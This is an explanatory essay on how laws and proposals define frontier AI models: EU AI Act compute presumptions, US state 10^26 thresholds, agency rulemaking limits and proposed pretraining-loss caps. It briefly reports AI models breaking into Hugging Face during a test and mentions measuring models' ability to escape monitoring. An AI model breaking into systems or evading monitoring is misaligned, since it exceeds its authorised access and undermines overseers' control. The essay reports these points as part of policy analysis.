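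The promises are voluntary but fairly demanding. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. In the extreme case, it would not develop or release a model whose risks it couldn't keep below those thresholds. The thresholds aren't comparative. A company can define them by what a model can do or by an estimate of the risk, and they shouldn't loosen because a competitor has released something more dangerous. Companies therefore use the moving comparison to select which models to examine, then decide what to do with them using limits set in advance. These limits can still change, though, because the text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why.

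Voluntary promises also depend on companies keeping them. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that Politico found in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. A better definition would hardly have helped, since it was already clear which companies had made the promise.

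### Why a chess program may not be AI in EU law

Many of the AI Act's rules apply only to an "AI system", which the Act defines as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission published guidance on this definition in February 2025 and adopted a version of it that July. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, list kinds of software that may fall outside the definition. One is "classical heuristics", meaning rules of thumb that find a good enough answer when an exact one would take too long. The guidelines give the example of a chess program that uses minimax and a scoring formula, which is Deep Blue's basic method.

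The legal reason is that the Act's preamble excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Without some such limit, the Act would have covered every spreadsheet. The programmer of a minimax program decides how it turns a position into a move, whereas a system trained on data derives part of its method from that data. The Commission stresses that the chess program can assess positions without learning from data.

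This exclusion depends on the program's method, not on whether machines have mastered chess. AlphaZero would count as AI because it used reinforcement learning, which the Commission lists as an AI technique. Stockfish has probably moved into the definition as it improved, the opposite of what we would expect from the AI effect, because it has used a neural network to score positions since 2020.

The exclusion is harder to defend as consistent. The Commission also counts "search and optimisation methods" as AI, and minimax is a search method. It counts expert systems too, although people write their rules, and gives early medical diagnosis programs as a prominent example. Later it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. The law firm Linklaters complains in *EU* that the guidelines "muddy the waters further".

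Another passage comes much closer to the AI effect. The Commission suggests that a system may be doing only basic data processing if people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years", so familiarity counts against a technique, whatever it does. The passage concerns optimisation and mentions logistic regression, a standard way of estimating a probability from past cases. Yet the Commission elsewhere gives a spam filter trained on labelled emails as an example of AI, and an engineer can build one with logistic regression. Long use may mean people understand a method's risks, but it doesn't change how the method works.

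Excluding the chess program has little practical effect, because the Commission says that most AI systems face no requirements under the Act. The exclusion could matter more for software that ranks job applicants. A firm that scores applicants with hand-written rules might argue that its rules are classical heuristics, and so avoid duties that a competitor using a trained model has to meet, even if both treat applicants equally unfairly.

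### How the comparison and the number work together

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. A model trained only to play chess doesn't qualify, however much computing its training took. The strictest rules apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The wording is close to Britain's, but "recorded" suggests that someone has measured the capabilities of the most advanced models.

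Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and hacking. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces these duties, along with Article 51, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

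The number is useful because nobody can compare a model with its rivals before it exists, but a developer has to plan its computing in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the procedure:

1. A developer that passes the threshold, or learns that it will, notifies the Commission within two weeks.
2. With the notification, it may argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, using test results or forecasts of them.
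3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The duties continue in the meantime, and the developer has to supply the evidence.
4. If the Commission accepts, the duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The possible combinations are:

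| Training compute | Among the most advanced? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | Yes | The duties apply |
| Above 10^25 | No | The duties apply until the Commission accepts the developer's argument |
| 10^25 or less | Yes | The model belongs to the class, but the Commission may have to find and designate it |
| 10^25 or less | No | No such duties, unless the Commission designates the model for an equivalent impact |

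In law, then, the comparison prevails over the number. The Commission expects the level of high-impact capabilities to change over time and states that the term does not mean "a fixed level of capabilities". But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that the number will matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives an office with few staff a definite cutoff. A developer that wants an exemption also has to tell the Commission that its new model isn't among the best, which it may not want its customers to know.

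The Commission judges whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. This makes the comparison a mixture of the moving and dated kinds, since each model faces the best models of its own date. A model that was at the frontier when its developer notified the Commission apparently stays in the class after others overtake it, because the guidelines describe no way out on that ground alone. (Developers of designated models can ask for a reassessment after six months if they have new reasons.)

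Suppose the Commission used the Epoch Capabilities Index and accepted GPT-6 Astra, with its score of 169, as one of the most advanced models of 2026. GPT-6 Astra would remain in the class. If a rival notified the Commission of a model with the same score in November 2027, when the best score might be 188, the rival could argue for an exemption. If the Commission agreed, the two companies would have different duties for equally capable models. That makes more sense if the aim is to learn about new capabilities than if it is to prevent harm.

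The Act's definition of systemic risk has a similar weakness. It covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. If hundreds of ordinary models could help a novice make a biological weapon, a lawyer might argue that the risk was no longer specific to the most advanced models and so fell outside the definition, even though the danger had grown. The Commission would probably resist this reading, since it lists biological and chemical incidents among the risks that developers must address.

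### Which way should the threshold move?

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art", taking account of better algorithms and hardware. These considerations can point in opposite directions. In its 2023 paper, the UK government reported that better algorithms roughly halved the computing needed for a given result each year. A threshold meant to track the abilities that 10^25 operations bought in 2023 should therefore have fallen by 2026 to

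10^25 ÷ 2³ ≈ 1.3 × 10^24

But the paper also reported that spending on computing for frontier models was tripling each year while its price fell by 30%. At those rates, the amount of computing grows by a factor of 3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 4.3 a year. A threshold meant to keep pace with the largest models should have risen to

10^25 × 4.3³ ≈ 8 × 10^26

These two results are only illustrations, because the 2023 rates may not have lasted. Caputo describes companies turning from ever larger training runs to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer before they answer. But the results differ by a factor of about 600, so the Commission must decide what the threshold is for before it can choose a new number. Since the Act defines the class by comparison with the best models, raising the threshold seems closer to the text, as long as the Commission also looks for efficient models below it.

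Most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted this to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. According to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), an internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026 but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although dozens of models were about to pass the threshold.

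The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, left the 10^25 figure unchanged but strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. According to the European Parliament's summary, the office gained sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model.

### Have officials paid more attention?

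An updated threshold would show that the law had kept up with the technology, but not that officials had noticed anything they would otherwise have missed. Evidence of that would be cases in which the definition led them to examine a model.

There is plenty of evidence that the EU has been preparing to classify and oversee AI models. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, brought together experts from September 2024 to June 2025 to work out how to classify models, and published six reports. The experts studied where to draw the line rather than what the newest models can do. The scientific panel can now alert the AI Office to a risky model, and the office can demand documents and access to the model (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

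There is less evidence of use. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 52.6*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its press release on the start of enforcement in August, mentions neither such a list nor any designated model. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These requests went to providers of general-purpose models, a much wider class than the most advanced models, so they don't show that the comparison directed anyone's attention.

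One incident suggests that it had not done so by the summer. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, though the office could not yet enforce the rules for these models when the break-in happened.

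The duty to notify, which resembles the registry that Toner and Fist suggest, is the part of the Act most likely to counter habituation, but it is triggered by a fixed threshold. Models are compared with one another only after that, and the comparison mainly helps developers whose models have fallen behind to get them removed from the Act's systemic-risk category.

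## Computing-power thresholds in American law

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations only creates a presumption, but the American states that regulate frontier AI define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever it can do. To apply this definition, nobody has to agree on whether the model is intelligent or remember how weak its predecessors were. But such thresholds go out of date, as American officials had already found with computers.

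Maas's review, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, cites the American export limit on computers in the 1990s, which the government had to update six times within a decade, as a case of "governance misspecification", in which lawmakers regulate a stand-in for what worries them and the stand-in later stops tracking that concern. (The limit applied to a machine's speed, whereas training compute is a total. A machine running at the original limit of 195 million operations a second would take about 16 billion years to perform 10^26 operations.) According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Clinton administration kept revising the limit to avoid hurting American computer makers. Despite these revisions, the measure itself eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

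### How 10^26 became the usual number

The figure comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. The order described dangerous models in general terms, for example as models that make it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. It told the Department of Commerce to work out technical conditions and update them regularly. In the meantime, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences.

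The most capable models of the period had used at most 5 × 10^25 operations, so a model above 10^26 would have needed at least twice as much computing as any of them. Nobody could be sure what such a model could do. The threshold was in effect a comparison with the models of that time, expressed as a number, and it was only a placeholder. The Trump administration later rescinded the order, but the number remained in use.

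In May 2024 California's senate passed a version of SB 1047 that made the comparison explicit. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computing "in 2024". Fixing the comparison to 2024 would have kept efficient models covered as methods improved. However, no model on the market had passed 10^26 by the end of that year, so a regulator would have had to guess how well such a model would have performed.

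After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the comparison, which had guarded against missing capable models, and added a cost condition to avoid covering cheap ones. To be covered, a model now had to take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

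Three states now have laws on frontier models, according to Maldonado's article for the Center for Data Innovation, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. New York's RAISE Act at first had a $100 million cost condition and also covered distilled models, which developers make by training a smaller model on a larger one's output. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. Illinois and a bipartisan draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act, have also matched California. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in applying SB 53 have consequences well beyond the state, and the other legislatures' actions seem to confirm this.

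| Measure | Which models it covers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data) | Rescinded |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Above 10^26, or expected to match a 2024 model above 10^26 | Amended |
| SB 1047, final version | Above 10^26 and costing over $100 million, until 2027 | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26, with the strictest rules only for developers with revenue of $500 million or more | Law |
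| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, since March 2026 | Law |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | Law |

SB 53 requires the state to reassess its definitions every year. Maldonado contrasts this with the EU, where the Commission can amend the threshold itself. She finds "no strong technical basis" for any of these thresholds.

### More models above the threshold

In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 operations. The threshold was meant to cover only a handful of models, but Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

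Unlike a fixed threshold, one set relative to the largest training run would not cover more models when every developer increases its computing by the same factor. Suppose five developers train models with 40, 20, 8, 3 and 1 × 10^25 operations. Two of the models are above 10^26, and three used at least a tenth as much computing as the largest. If every developer uses five times as much each year, four models are above 10^26 the next year and all five are the year after. The number that used at least a tenth as much as the largest stays at three. It would grow only if more developers reached a tenth of the leader's computing.

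Such a rule would be hard to follow, though, because the leading companies usually keep their training compute secret from competitors. A developer near the cutoff couldn't tell whether the rule applied to it unless a regulator collected everyone's figures and announced the largest.

Secrecy also makes the projections uncertain, since outsiders have to estimate how much computing most models used. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing behind Claude. If they have also overestimated it for other companies' models, fewer models may pass 10^26 than Epoch AI projected.

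### Capable models below it

The same disclosure showed how a fixed threshold can miss strong models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. He credited rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text, so Anthropic had not left out a large part of the work. But Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that Kaplan wrote only "most", so the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more. California's definition may therefore still cover Anthropic's strongest models but miss many slightly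 weaker ones.

The revenue condition doesn't help here. However rich a developer is, its model has to pass 10^26 operations to count as a frontier model.

An estimate of how fast methods improve shows how quickly a threshold can become too high. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If that rate held from the autumn of 2023, the computing needed to match a model that would then have taken 10^26 operations fell to

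- 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 after one year
- 10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 after two years
- 10^26 ÷ 6³ ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 after three years

By the autumn of 2026, then, a developer could match that model with less than 0.5% of the computing power at which the state laws begin to apply.

Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) describes a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders. He said that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that it had recommended 10^25 since June. In his view, relying on 10^26 alone had left the July break-in at Hugging Face outside the rules. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he thinks it trains models more efficiently. If he is right, the proposal is more credible because it would burden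 Anthropic more than its rivals.

But a tenfold cut would not last long. At a sixfold gain each year, better methods make up a factor of ten in

ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years

or about fifteen months. Under the slower rate that the UK government reported in 2023, a doubling of efficiency each year, the cut would last a little over three years.

A lower threshold also covers more models that few people worry about. David Sacks, a technology investor, raised this objection in October to a bill circulating in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he said a threshold of 10^25 would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A revenue condition like California's would meet much of this objection, since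 few start-ups take in $500 million.

No choice of number solves the problem completely, because developers differ in how efficiently they use computing power. If one developer is ten times as efficient as another, its model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is as good as the other's trained with 5 × 10^26, but only the second passes a threshold of 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 covers both. But it also covers a weaker model that the less efficient developer trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, and not an equally good one that the more efficient developer trained with 2 × 10^24. Lowering the threshold therefore moves the unfairness to weaker models, which may be worth doing if those are less dangerous.

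Developers can also get a capable model without a large training run of their own by deriving a smaller model from a larger one. Maldonado lists several ways to do this, including distillation. Reasoning models add another difficulty because much of their computing happens after training, as they answer each question.

### Why federal agencies are slow to change a number

The obvious way to keep a threshold from going out of date is to let somebody change it. In federal law, this usually means that Congress writes a general definition in a statute and an agency then writes a more exact one in a regulation. Agencies can change regulations more easily than Congress can change a statute, but the process is still slow. An agency normally has to publish its proposal, invite comments, answer them and publish the final rule, then wait at least 30 days before it takes effect. For rules with large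 economic effects, a White House office also reviews the costs and benefits, which typically adds several months.

Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, report estimates of six months to more than four years for making a rule. The Department of Transportation's own average is 1.5 years and the Food and Drug Administration's is 3.5. Small changes to a definition may go faster. If AI methods improve sixfold a year, however, a computing threshold that was right when the agency began would be too high by a factor of

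- 6^1.5 ≈ 15 after 1.5 years
- 6^3.5 ≈ 530 after 3.5 years

An agency would have the same trouble with a cutoff set ten points below the best score on Epoch AI's index. At 14 points a year, the best score would rise by 21 points in the year and a half that an average transport rule takes.

A regulator might try to avoid these updates by tying its rule to a standard that someone else keeps current. Federal agencies can adopt a technical standard in a regulation, but they have to name a particular version, and the regulation doesn't change when the standard does. An agency that wrote a private capability index into a regulation might therefore be stuck with the index and benchmarks as they were on that day.

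Agencies also need the authority to define the term. Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this rule, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now accept an agency's interpretation only if it persuades them.

*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with small electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for them, but its definition left some cases unclear. In 2010 the department decided that motors of up to three horsepower counted. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be "small". In 2011 a federal court upheld the department's reading because the statute was ambiguous and the reading was reasonable. Today the court would have to decide for itself which reading was better,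 and the department would have a harder case.

The same thing could happen to "frontier". Congress could pass a law like the May 2024 version of SB 1047, covering any model as good as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If an agency then announced that the equivalent threshold for 2028 was 10^24 operations, a developer could challenge that figure unless Congress had clearly allowed the agency to set it. Even if Congress had clearly allowed the agency to update a computing threshold, the agency might not be able to switch to another measure, as officials eventually needed to do for supercomputers.

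Two further doctrines limit how much Congress can delegate to agencies. Courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance, and Van Arsdale and Frazier think that defining frontier AI could be such a matter. Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but this test has been easy to pass. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

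These are limits on federal agencies, so they don't explain why California, New York and Illinois chose a fixed number. The final version of SB 1047 shows that a state legislature was willing to let an agency change such a number. A more likely reason is that companies can check a number easily and before they start training.

### What Congress could do

Congress can remove most of these obstacles in the statute. It can tell an agency how often to update a definition, let it issue a rule before taking comments, or waive the usual procedure altogether. An agency can sometimes skip the procedure on its own for "good cause". One agency used this exception for decades to set weekly limits on sales of farm produce, because it couldn't predict markets and weather more than a month ahead. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced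 AI chips to China.

Congress can also let a definition change without a new rule each time. The federal pesticide law defines "pest" to include any organism that the head of the responsible agency declares to be one. The federal drug law ties the meaning of "drug" to current and future versions of the United States Pharmacopoeia, a published list of medicines and standards. Congress has also required the consumer safety regulator to adopt future revisions of a private standard for toys.

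Some existing regimes resemble comparative definitions of AI. The maker of a generic drug can get a less rigorous review if it shows that its product is similar enough to an approved one. The Toxic Substances Control Act has special rules for any "new" chemical, meaning any that is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of chemicals made in the United States. *Legal Considerations* suggests a similar definition for AI, under which a model would leave the frontier category once regulators understood its abilities and risks. This is close to Anderljung and colleagues' idea of comparing new models with ones that inspectors have cleared. Officials would focus on what they don't yet know, and a competitor's new release would not remove a model from the category.

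Maldonado wants Congress to ask the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation for a definition based on dangerous capabilities, with a process for regular updates. American law could accommodate that, or a moving comparison, as long as Congress said clearly who could change what. Measuring capabilities well enough to defend the result in court would be harder, because developers could dispute a model's score on almost any benchmark, whereas anyone can check whether a motor has three horsepower.

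### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that updating the threshold is enough, because he thinks "the model" is the wrong thing to regulate. Companies alter their models almost weekly, and future models may keep learning while people use them, so it may be unclear where one model ends and the next begins. He also notes that thresholds designed before reasoning models existed would have missed some of those models, although they were plainly at the frontier. He would instead regulate the companies that build frontier AI, covering all their models, released or not, and how they manage safety and security.

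A rule of this kind would cover Anthropic, and therefore its Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It also suits duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting its computers from thieves or investigating incidents. A company changes less from year to year than its models do, and better algorithms don't make it smaller.

Somebody still has to decide which companies are at the frontier. Revenue is easy to check, but it doesn't measure how capable a company's AI is. A small, well-funded laboratory with strong researchers and no product could build a dangerous model with almost no revenue. A large retailer could pass $500 million in revenue without building any AI, so lawmakers need a second condition to exclude it. California's second condition is the 10^26 threshold, which brings back the original problem in a milder form. Spending on AI research might be a better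 test than revenue, since a developer has to spend money before it has anything to sell.

(Ball's own proposal is voluntary. Companies that submitted to private overseers, whom the government would authorise, would gain protection from lawsuits over what users do with their models.)

### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a different quantity to regulate, *pretraining loss*, and proposed that developers compare their models by it (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, developers then reward it for good answers and successful work.

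Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts after the first stage. If it gives the correct tokens in a test passage the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its loss is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. Raising that probability to one half would lower the loss to 0.69, which is better. *Perplexity*, e raised to the power of the loss, converts the loss into an equivalent number of equally likely choices, four in the first case and two in the second.

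*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a stated milestone, and then to set the next limit. Each limit is fixed, but developers would move it because they had learned something about safety. In this respect it is better than a threshold that moves whenever somebody trains a larger model.

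Loss also has an advantage over training compute. When researchers find a more efficient algorithm, a model can reach the same loss with less computing, so a limit on loss doesn't go out of date the way the 10^26 threshold does. Developers can measure loss before the second stage of training and, as Kaplan (2026) acknowledges in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, use it to forecast how strong a model will be.

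OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models tested on text from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would take around eleven months to reduce the loss from 0.70 to 0.68. At the recent rate, it would take less than seven weeks, which leaves little time to develop better ways of monitoring AI.

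Kaplan welcomed the proposal but thought that loss alone was a poor basis for a limit. His main objection is that it ignores everything a model learns in the second stage. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and Radar Digital report his examples, which use scores from AECI, Anthropic's internal index of capability:

| Models | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
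| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same | 130, 133 and 140 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own figures show little difference on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. An official who followed only this measure would have thought that AI hardly improved between 2023 and late 2025, even though reasoning models appeared in that period.

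Kaplan also expects companies to get round such a limit. They could easily adjust training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. The limit could also push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models to behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage, and Kaplan says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

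Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the terms in the formula add up to 12 for both. If the first divides the passage into 15 tokens and the second into 20, their losses are 12 ÷ 15 = 0.8 and 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6. A limit of 0.7 would stop only the second model. Regulators could correct for this by dividing by the number of letters instead, but they would also need every company to use the same test passages and keep them out of the training data.

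Besides loss, Kaplan would track three things: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work. This covers more of what people are worried about, but a company can measure a finished model's capability only after building it. Training compute and loss are useful earlier, so it might be sensible to use them to decide which models evaluators should prepare to examine, and to use tests of the finished model to decide what the company may do with it.

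Developers could adopt such limits themselves without waiting years for a federal rule, but they could abandon them at any time unless a legislature made them binding.
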